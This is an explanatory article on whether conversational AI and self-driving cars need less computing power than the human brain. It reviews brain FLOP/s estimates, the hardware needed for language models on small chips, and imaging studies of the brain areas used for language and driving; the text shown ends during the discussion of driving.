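# Do conversational AI and self-driving cars need less computing power than the human brain?

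## What is being compared, and why do people doubt small chips?

Conversational AI and self-driving cars use digital computers to perform, in real time, tasks that people do with their brains. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude takes in text or speech and produces a reply. A driving system takes in camera images, often with radar or laser measurements as well, and produces steering, braking and acceleration. Whether either needs less computing power than a human brain depends on two quantities with no fixed relationship: how much computing the brain does, which is a question for neuroscience, and how much the task takes once good software exists for it, which is a question for engineering.

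Many people doubt that a small chip could be enough for conversation or driving, because the brain is very large and these tasks seem to occupy a good part of it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a classic version of this argument in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he called it "probably foolish" to expect human-level machine intelligence before there was hardware as powerful as a brain. He allowed that weaker hardware might be enough if people would settle for a very slow mind, though he thought this far-fetched. That exception doesn't help with conversation or driving, because both require quick responses.

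The weak step in the argument is inferring that a task needs a big brain because a big brain does it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of sums a second. An onlooker who judged how much computing power arithmetic needs by looking at her machine would wrongly conclude that it takes a $5,000 computer.

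Copying every internal step of a machine can take far more computing power than doing the machine's job. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz, or three million clock ticks a second. A programmer who tried to imitate it exactly on a PC struggled to reach full speed on a 3 GHz processor, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, 25 MHz PCs had run the same games well, with only small errors in the picture.

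How hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computing power it needs. Chess feels hard, but Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that playing it much better than a human takes a brain very much smaller than an insect's. Vision looked easy because people see without conscious effort. In 1966 Seymour Papert at MIT wrote up a summer project, reportedly for ten students, that included many of the problems computer-vision researchers still work on.

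### Operations, parameters and tokens

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Makers of phone and car chips more often quote TOPS, trillions of operations per second on low-precision numbers, so the two figures for a single chip can differ a lot. Both are peak ratings, which measure what a chip could do under ideal conditions. Chips achieve less in practice, and the ratings don't measure how much computing a task requires.

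Comparisons between brains and chips cover such wide ranges that people use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. A brain budget is an estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough, with the right software, to do what the human brain does. Published budgets differ by several orders of magnitude. A person in conversation is also using their brain to see, breathe and stay upright, so it is fairer to compare a chatbot with only the part of the budget that talking plausibly uses, called its task share. Likewise, it is fairer to compare a self-driving car with the task share of driving.

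Chatbots are neural networks, and driving systems rely heavily on such networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of learned numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the network on an enormous quantity of examples and adjusting the parameters a little each time. Inference is running the finished network. Training a large model can occupy a data centre for months, but afterwards anyone who has the file of parameters can copy it to another machine. The doubt about small chips is therefore about inference, since a phone that runs a chatbot doesn't have to train it.

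A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces them one at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch parameters from memory. So the chip's memory capacity matters, and so does its memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. Byrnes's example is the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. It can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but fetches only 10¹² bytes per second, so it could do about eighty operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

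### A superintelligence on a 286

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite extreme from Vinge in late 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo asked how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving algorithms alone, and cited an OpenAI figure of a 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", perhaps with worse fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". His guess for human programmers was weaker. He would not be surprised if the best they could manage, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work, was general intelligence on a home computer from 1995.

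The 286 is an Intel processor from 1982 with 134,000 transistors, and a 12 MHz version ran two to three million instructions a second. The claim goes well beyond talking and driving, and nobody can test it, because it concerns software that only a superintelligence could write. Yudkowsky's reasoning was that switching to a different algorithm often saves far more computation than running the same one more efficiently. That supports large savings in general but not the specific figure of a 286, and Byrnes knew of no written justification for it.

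He did find an emphatic rebuttal in a forum comment. Its author picked a task that any human-equivalent system should manage, catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away, and counted clock cycles. Suppose the computer needs three images to work out the ball's path. Each is 320 by 240 pixels in shades of grey, so 76,800 pixels at one byte each. To find the ball, the program does nine multiplications and nine additions at every pixel, which is what it takes to compare the pixel with its immediate neighbours. On a 286 a multiplication takes 13 clock cycles and an addition 7, and at 12.5 MHz a cycle lasts 80 nanoseconds. Then:

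- cycles per pixel: (9 × 13) + (9 × 7) = 180
- time per pixel: 180 × 80 nanoseconds = 14.4 microseconds
- time per image: 76,800 × 14.4 microseconds ≈ 1.1 seconds

Processing three images takes 3.3 seconds, and by then the ball is on the ground. The commenter thought this estimate favored the 286, because actually finding a ball takes more than eighteen operations per pixel and the count omits the time spent moving numbers in and out of the processor's few registers. The commenter also miscalculated the time needed to load each image into memory, giving 220 nanoseconds for each two-byte word when four cycles of 80 nanoseconds make 320. Correcting this raises the loading time from about 8.5 to about 12 milliseconds per image, which is still negligible beside the 1.1 seconds needed to process it.

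An engineer who had worked on computer vision before it used neural networks answered that nobody with so slow a machine would write the program that way. People were already sorting tomatoes by computer vision in 1985, using algorithms that worked on single pixels because a calculation over every pixel's neighbourhood was far too slow. For the ball, the engineer proposed looking at fewer pixels. Using one pixel from each four-by-four block leaves 4,800. At the same 14.4 microseconds each, they take about 0.07 seconds, so three images take about 0.2 seconds, which is shorter than a gentle throw. Once the program has found its target, it can track it from frame to frame by processing only a small rectangle around it. When the engineer did this with a program that ran at 8 frames a second on the whole processor, it reached 30 frames a second on 5% of the processor, using about a seventy-fifth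 of the computing per frame. Human eyes work similarly, with sharp vision only in a small patch at the centre of the view and coarse vision around it.

Through a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a tennis ball four metres away is about five pixels wide, so the engineer's grid, which samples every fourth pixel, would touch it roughly once. The program would have to go back and check the skipped pixels wherever something looked promising, and it would sometimes miss. Nobody in the exchange ran either program on a 286. Still, the reply shows that the 1.1 seconds is a sound lower bound only for an algorithm that does eighteen operations at every pixel of every image, not for ball-catching in general. The same problem affects any argument that a task "needs" a certain number of operations, including arguments that start from the number of operations a brain performs.

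Byrnes thought the point about pixels plausible, and added an objection about memory. The 286 uses 24-bit addresses, so it can address only 2²⁴ bytes of memory, or 16 MB, however clever the program. His hunch is that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge to support human-equivalent behaviour, and that the chip is too slow to make up the difference by working things out when it needs them. A 286 could also swap data in from a disk, but the disks of the time were far slower than memory. How much knowledge a competent talker needs is an open question, so this objection is also a hunch. It is stronger than the pixel count, though, because a limit on stored information applies to every algorithm that needs that information in memory.

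### What old PCs can run

Hobbyists have tried something close to the 286 experiment with existing language models. According to one of them in Slashdot's *Can You Run the Llama 2 LLM on DOS?*, the conventional wisdom is that running a language model on one's own machine takes a high-performance computer with a powerful graphics card. Yeo (2025), a security researcher in Singapore, adapted a small open-source program to run such models on PCs from the 1990s onwards. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 2.08 tokens a second on a 66 MHz 486, an Intel chip two generations after the 286. A model with 15 million parameters produced 0.43 tokens a second on a Pentium laptop from 1996.

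Yeo's program can't run on a 286 because it needs a 32-bit processor. Hackaday's *Not-So-Large Language Model Fits On A Floppy Disk* named the older 16-bit chips as the next challenge. Memory is also an obstacle, as Byrnes's objection would suggest. *vellm*, a similar program for old PCs, needs 24 MB to run the 15-million-parameter model, even with each parameter stored in about one byte.

EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* tested a wider range of model sizes on a Pentium II, a chip from 1997. The chip produced 39 tokens a second with a 260,000-parameter model and about one a second with a 15-million-parameter model. For a billion-parameter model, EXO Labs used a partial run to estimate a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token. PC Gamer's *Forget megabucks Nvidia GPUs, apparently all you need to run an LLM* compared that with reports of the same model running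 at 40 tokens a second on Arm processors, the type found in phones, and 200 on graphics chips, which is about 20,000 times the Pentium II's estimated speed.

People speak two or three words a second, and a 1997 processor running the smallest model is easily fast enough to match that. But that model learned from simple children's stories and can only continue them, not answer questions. The billion-parameter model can answer questions, but on the same chip a twenty-token reply would take over half an hour. Asking whether a small chip can run a language model is therefore useful only if we specify how good the conversation has to be.

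### What counts as talking and driving

The lowest standard for conversation is fluent chat, which means grammatical replies that stay on the subject over several turns, at the speed of speech. A system can meet this standard while knowing little and getting facts wrong. Well-informed chat also requires the general knowledge of a well-read person, mostly correct. The next level is that of the best assistants, which handle specialist questions in law, medicine, programming and mathematics and work through long documents. No single person talks at that level across all those subjects, so if it takes a lot of hardware, that isn't evidence that ordinary human conversation does too.

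In supervised driving, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and takes over when it makes a mistake. A car that is driverless in a limited area has nobody responsible for watching the road, but it drives only on streets, and sometimes only in weather, that its developers have prepared it for. A car that is driverless anywhere can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could, which is the standard human drivers set. Each level is much harder to reach than the one before. Yudkowsky recalled in the debate with Ngo that driving had looked well suited to machine learning until the last 0.1% of driving conditions proved hard to handle. Comparing the chip in a supervised car with a human brain also overstates what the chip can do, because the person behind the wheel handles the hard cases.

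### How small is small?

"Small chip" can mean anything from the controller in a washing machine to a graphics card the size of a shoebox. The figures below are rough and mix high-precision and low-precision ratings, so differences smaller than tenfold don't mean much.

| Hardware | Peak operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 286 (1982) | 10⁶ | 16 MB at most |
| Microcontroller | 10⁸ | often under 1 MB |
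| Phone | 10¹³ | around 10 GB |
| Computer for automated driving | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | tens of GB |
| Gaming graphics card | 10¹⁴, more at low precision | tens of GB |
| Data-centre server with eight accelerators | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | around 1,000 GB |

An accelerator is a chip built mainly for the multiplications and additions that neural networks use. Phones and driving computers contain smaller ones, which is why a phone is rated five orders of magnitude above a microcontroller. The microcontroller is about a hundred times faster than a 286 but often has less memory than a 286 could address, so Byrnes's objection applies to it more strongly. The driving computer's rating is close to the gaming card's and well above the phone's, which may surprise readers who think of it as similar to the modest chips that run a car's windows and brakes.

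## How much computation does the brain do?

The brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. It has no FLOP/s rating like a chip's because it doesn't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers. To express its activity in FLOP/s, researchers have to decide how much of that activity a computer would need to reproduce. Joseph Carlsmith made the most detailed attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His background is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

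His shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), uses an analogy to explain what such an estimate can show. Suppose people want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether they have enough bricks. They know of only one similar bridge. If that bridge is brick, they can count its bricks. If it has 100,000, they know that 100,000 is enough, but they don't know the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, they first have to work out how many bricks would do the same job as that much steel. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no definite answer.

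Studying the brain can suggest how many FLOP/s would be enough to match its abilities. But the minimum needed could be much lower, and we can't find it by studying the brain alone.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to perform its tasks. What happens inside a neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out much of the cell's internal detail.

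The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels from a neuron along a branching fibre. The branches end at synapses, which are connections to other neurons. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Each arrival is one spike through synapse, and the estimate multiplies the number of these by the cost of modelling one:

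- synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- average spikes per neuron per second: 0.1 to 1
- spikes through synapses per second: 10¹³ to 10¹⁵
- FLOP per spike through synapse: 1 to 100
- total: 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The figure of 1 FLOP corresponds to the simplest model, in which each arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's running total. The figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications.

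A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, a set of equations from the 1950s that describes the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. Adding the two estimates together at most doubles the total, a small change in a range this wide.

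A more recent survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), supports the synapse counts but gives higher firing rates. It reports that neurons in human recordings often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and that some reach 10 to 20 during a task. The higher rates may be partly because electrodes pick up busy neurons more easily than quiet ones. The survey's most precise synapse count is about 164 trillion for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If each of those synapses received 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, the total would be 8 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second, which is still inside Carlsmith's range.

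The estimate also has to cover learning and signals other than spikes, and these are its least certain parts. Carlsmith guesses that neither adds much computation. Many of the changes involved in learning are slow, so a computer could calculate them less often. The other signals include chemicals that spread through the tissue, electric fields and the activity of cells other than neurons. He accepts that some of these may be important to how the brain works, but they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes, so including them should take little extra computation. Several experts agreed with him and some didn't. He also warns that his way of finding interviewees may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

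He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thought it unlikely, with a probability under 10%, that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary, which is close to a physical limit on conventional computing with the brain's energy supply. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and they assume software that "may be very hard to create" and a computer with enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

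### Scaling up from vision

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to take a task that computers already do and estimate what share of the brain does the same task. If a program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, then 10¹³ FLOP/s might be enough to do the work of the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres, each of which carries signals about one small patch of the image. Moravec took the job of each fibre to be signalling an edge or a movement in its patch, and robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one of those. The calculation is then:

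- a million detections: 10⁸ instructions
- ten images a second: 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second)
- a whole brain, about 100,000 times as large as the retina: 10¹⁴ instructions per second

An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Moravec also pointed out that his figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time.

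Moravec checked his estimate against chess in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because there is no separate evidence for that fraction. Christiano's comparison of chess programs with insect brains also suggests that good chess takes much less computing than Deep Blue used.

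A more serious problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in lighting, and signals when something expected is missing. Carlsmith estimated that neural networks like those trained to predict the firing of the retina's output cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. He was very unsure of his estimate, because it depends on the size of the image and on how much the computation grows when a network has to predict a million cells. The networks also don't fully reproduce the retina, though they do better on natural images than various other models.

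Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. Moravec's factor of 100,000 comes from volume, but the brain has only about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina. Carlsmith considers factors from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Applied to Moravec's retina estimate, those factors give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain. Applied to the neural network estimates, they give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These results span eight orders of magnitude, so the method can't narrow the answer much. Carlsmith treats the high figures as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, since nobody has shown that doing what the retina does takes networks that large.

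His other case is the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. By 2020, neural networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match them.

Estimating the whole brain's computation from this means guessing how much of the brain's capacity is used for this kind of sorting and how much more computing the network would need to match people. It would need more because it makes mistakes that people don't, usually works from smaller images, and recognizes fewer categories.

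| Case | Share of the brain that does this job | Extra computing to match people | Result for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle case, a network that needs 100 times as much computation uses 10¹² FLOP/s, and dividing that by a share of 0.1% to 0.01% gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up", but they are still somewhat useful because the estimate exceeds 10¹⁷ only if both guesses take extreme values. He counts this as weak evidence that the range from the mechanistic method isn't far too low.

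A few people have compared how fast brains and computers move information, then inferred how much arithmetic would accompany it. Carlsmith mentions this method only briefly and didn't check the numbers. Christiano made a loose estimate that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a graphics chip for data centres, which would suggest a budget of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts got a much higher estimate. It counted 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and treated each as one step across a network, a measure that engineers also use for supercomputers. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the computers it compared had roughly 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second. At that ratio, the brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the ratio comes from how engineers build supercomputers, and there is no obvious reason why a brain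 should share it. The mechanistic method allows only 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse.

### Why less might be enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and argues for the low end of nearly every input. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better guess than 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses. He traces the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk, and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the well-connected pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 than 1 per second. He estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and counts 1 FLOP for each. To support the 1 FLOP figure, he cites a paper on how the input branches of cortical neurons might work, in which the operations amount to "some ANDs and ORs", which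 are simpler than an addition.

This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Byrnes calls "a very conservative upper bound" because it still measures the computation needed to imitate neurons. He compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, in a few ticks of its clock, or it can simulate the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip as the chip multiplies them. Both give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Besides the Super Nintendo, Byrnes gives the example of a program that simulates every transistor in very old video games. In 2011, even the fastest PC couldn't use it to run Pong, a game from 1972, at full speed.

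On this view, a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip and reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100. Byrnes says he has no justification for that number. The analogies support his view that the estimate is too high, but they don't show by how much. People already know how to multiply without simulating a calculator, but nobody yet knows how to write the brain's methods as a program. He worries most that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more computing to make up for it.

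The brain may also do more computation than its tasks require, for biological reasons. Carlsmith notes that neurons are noisy and that groups of them often behave alike, so modelling each one separately may be unnecessary. The brain also had to evolve by modifying earlier brains, grow from a limited set of genes, run on little energy and fit in a head. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may be an example of the resulting inefficiency. It contains 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and Byrnes thinks it is mainly a workaround for how slowly neurons pass signals. Signals travel far faster in a chip, so a computer might need to do much less of what the cerebellum does.

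Overall, Carlsmith finds the arguments for estimates below his range more convincing than those for estimates above it. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler compared AI systems for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He also reached a fairly low estimate, which AI Impacts lists as less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Why it might take more

The most important argument for a larger budget is that a neuron may do much more than add up its inputs. Its input branches, called dendrites, can produce small spikes and combine signals before they reach the cell body. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep neural networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that if every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. That total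 is 10,000 times the most he allows.

The network's computation is enough to imitate a neuron, but the neuron's job may need less. The network is only one way of imitating a neuron, and nobody chose its parts for their similarity to neurons. It also isn't clear that a brain would perform worse if its neurons followed a simpler rule. If neurons did require as much computation as the network, no phone or car would have anything close to a brain's computing power.

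Timing could also raise the figure. If the brain uses very small differences in spike timing, a computer would have to track spike times more precisely than the mechanistic estimate assumes. And if synapses need regular updates even when no spike arrives, an estimate based on the number of spikes would miss those updates.

The highest recent figures for the brain's own computing power need more scepticism. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put it between 86 petaFLOP/s and 1.72 exaFLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸. They multiplied three numbers:

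- neurons: 86 billion
- FLOP per spike fired: 1,000 to 10,000, roughly one for each synapse that feeds the neuron
- spikes per neuron per second: 1,000 to 2,000

The last number is the fastest a neuron could fire, because it can't fire again for half a millisecond to a millisecond after each spike. The calculation is therefore for a brain in which every neuron fires at its maximum rate at once, hundreds or thousands of times the average rate. With 0.1 to 4 spikes a second, the same formula gives about 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range.

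Ma and Guo get an even higher figure, 6.24 exaFLOP/s, by estimating how much information the brain could store in patterns of spikes and assuming that it processes all of that information every 50 milliseconds. The storage estimate depends on the brain being able to distinguish moments 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds apart. This is the Planck time, an interval so short that current physics can't describe what happens within it. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so the result is very weak evidence of what a real brain does.

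### Simulating the biology is a bigger job

Some very large estimates are of a different quantity, the computing power needed to copy a brain's inner workings. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that there was none.

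A chatbot or a driving computer only has to produce good outputs, so neither has to match the computing power needed to emulate a brain. That amount also depends on how detailed the emulation is. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then researchers at Oxford, covered possibilities from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. For the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible, AI Impacts gives the study's figures as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

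Even simple simulations of the brain's biology can take a lot of computation, because they typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates a second, although only 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses in that time. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike reaches it avoid most of these updates, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that they could cut the total computation by a few orders of magnitude.

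In many simulations, the neurons take less computation than the synapses. The simplest common neuron model adds up inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for all 86 billion. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron can take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond or more, which brings the total to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips. Each second of simulated activity took 65 to 119 seconds to compute. Lu and colleagues fitted the simulation to brain scans, and its predictions of how people would rate the emotional content of pictures correlated moderately with the real ratings (0.66, where 1 would be perfect).

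An earlier simulation covered only the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons. It ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer, which was capable of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Its designers tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. A camera controller could do something similar with a tiny fraction of the computing. Both projects show that a program can use a lot of computing to imitate neurons without gaining much ability. They don't show how well an accurate copy of a human brain would perform, because neither had a map of a real human brain's synapses, and no such map exists.

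### Two reference values

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ (instructions) | Efficient programs for the retina's job, scaled up by volume |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ at most | One operation per spike through synapse |
| Drexler | under 10¹⁵ | AI systems for narrow tasks, compared with parts of the brain |
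| Carlsmith, mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Signals between neurons, with room for complications |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | An image classifier, scaled up by guessed shares |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Spikes through synapses, at a supercomputer's ratio of arithmetic to communication |
| Carlsmith, retina networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up |
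| Ma and Guo | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸ | Every neuron at its maximum rate, or a theoretical storage limit |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ | Emulation at three levels of biological detail |
| Deep network for each neuron | 10²¹ | Close imitation of each neuron's behaviour |

Newer work hasn't produced an agreed figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing available to whole civilisations, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain but says the question "has no canonical answer". It gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, which excludes several of the estimates above.

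The comparisons with chatbots and cars below use two estimates of the brain's computation, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Moravec based the lower one on the computation done by vision programs, and Byrnes reached it by counting spikes. Carlsmith thinks the higher one is more likely than not enough to match the brain. Both are lower than most estimates in the table, which makes the test stricter. A system that needs less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s also needs less than any of the larger estimates.

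The wider range still matters because it can change the result for systems near the reference values. A phone rated at 10¹³ operations per second has a tenth of the brain's computing power by the lower reference value, but the two are equal if 10¹³ is enough to do what a brain does. If the right figure is 10¹⁷, a driving computer rated at 10¹⁵ has only a hundredth of the brain's computing power, though driving still takes the same number of operations.

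## How much of the brain do talking and driving use?

Comparing a chip with the share of the brain that a task uses, instead of the whole brain, can change the result a lot. If a task uses a tenth of the brain, its share of the lower reference value is 10¹³ FLOP/s, about what a phone is rated at.

Brain scans measure tissue rather than FLOP, so we have to make an assumption to turn a share of the tissue into a share of the computing. We assume that grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of the synapses, does about the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre everywhere. This is crude because the cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons in roughly a tenth of its volume. A task that relies on the cerebellum therefore uses a much larger share of the brain's neurons than of its volume.

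### The language network

Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of local brain activity. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, scanned 772 people while they read sentences and strings of pronounceable nonsense words. Subtracting the nonsense-word scans from the sentence scans removes the activity that comes from merely seeing letters and leaves activity in the tissue that deals with words, grammar and the meaning of sentences.

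That tissue averaged 22.1 cm³. Wolna and colleagues give this as about 3.5% of grey matter, but their own average for total grey matter, 942 cm³, would make it nearer 2.3%. About two-thirds of the tissue lies in five areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes. Many participants also memorised patterns of flashing squares, a hard task without words, and the language areas responded little or not at all.

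Damage to these areas impairs language. But Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) write in *What does it mean to understand language?* that even severe damage can leave a person's concepts intact. They also note that the areas respond as strongly to the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible one about walking a dog. They argue that the language network works out only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words, and passes it to other parts of the brain for deeper understanding.

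If so, 3.5% is too low for a proper conversation. In *Probabilistic atlas for the language network*, Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of comparison on 806 people and noted that it deliberately excludes hearing, moving the mouth, and following a discourse as a whole. A listener also has to work out what the speaker believes and wants, which uses a separate set of areas. Casto and colleagues consider the evidence that information is passed on to other areas clear only for these. They expect the same for areas that deal with physical objects and places, but the evidence is weaker.

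In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses more generously that "at least 10%ish" of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information that language models also have, from grammar to celebrity gossip. He includes parts of the temporal lobe, the angular gyrus, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. He used scans and studies of brain damage to help choose these areas, but the total is a rough personal judgment. He says "at least" because almost every part of the cortex probably holds some information that a language model also has.

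The share of the brain to count therefore depends on how good the conversation must be. Casto and colleagues think shallow understanding may be enough to exchange pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listen to a spouse's complaints. If so, fluent chat might need little more than the language network, but well-informed chat needs at least the areas on Byrnes's list.

### The areas that drivers use

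Nobody seems to have measured the volume of brain that driving uses, as Wolna and colleagues did for language. Studies of driving mostly name the regions involved, and they use simulators because people can't drive a real car inside a scanner. In *Neural substrates of driving behaviour* (Spiers and Maguire, 2007), people drove through a simulated central London and afterwards reported what they had been thinking. Starting, turning, reversing and stopping all involved the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, and parts of the parietal lobe and the cerebellum. Each action also involved some areas of its own.

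Other studies broadly agree. *The Racer's Brain* lists the areas that nine of them found. Most report activity in the strips of cortex that control and sense movement, and in the rear of the parietal lobe, which helps to relate what a person sees to where things are. Activity in the prefrontal cortex is less consistent. *Driving With Distraction* describes the whole network as reaching into every major lobe. A network this widespread could still be a small part of the brain, since the language network is almost as widespread and takes up only a few percent.

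Watching the road may use more of the brain than steering does. Navarro and Reynaud (2023), in *Hands off, brain off?*, combined 11 studies that compared driving with being driven. Only two regions, both in the movement and touch areas of the left hemisphere, were more consistently active in people who were driving, while several others were more consistently active in those who were just watching. The comparison cancels out brain activity common to both conditions, so it doesn't show how much there is.

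Driving's demand on the brain also changes from moment to moment. Schweizer, Kan and colleagues (2013), in *Brain activity during driving with distraction*, found that right turns added little brain activity compared with driving straight ahead, while left turns through oncoming traffic added much more. A driving computer has to be fast enough for the left turn, so an average over a quiet journey would understate the share of the brain that driving needs.

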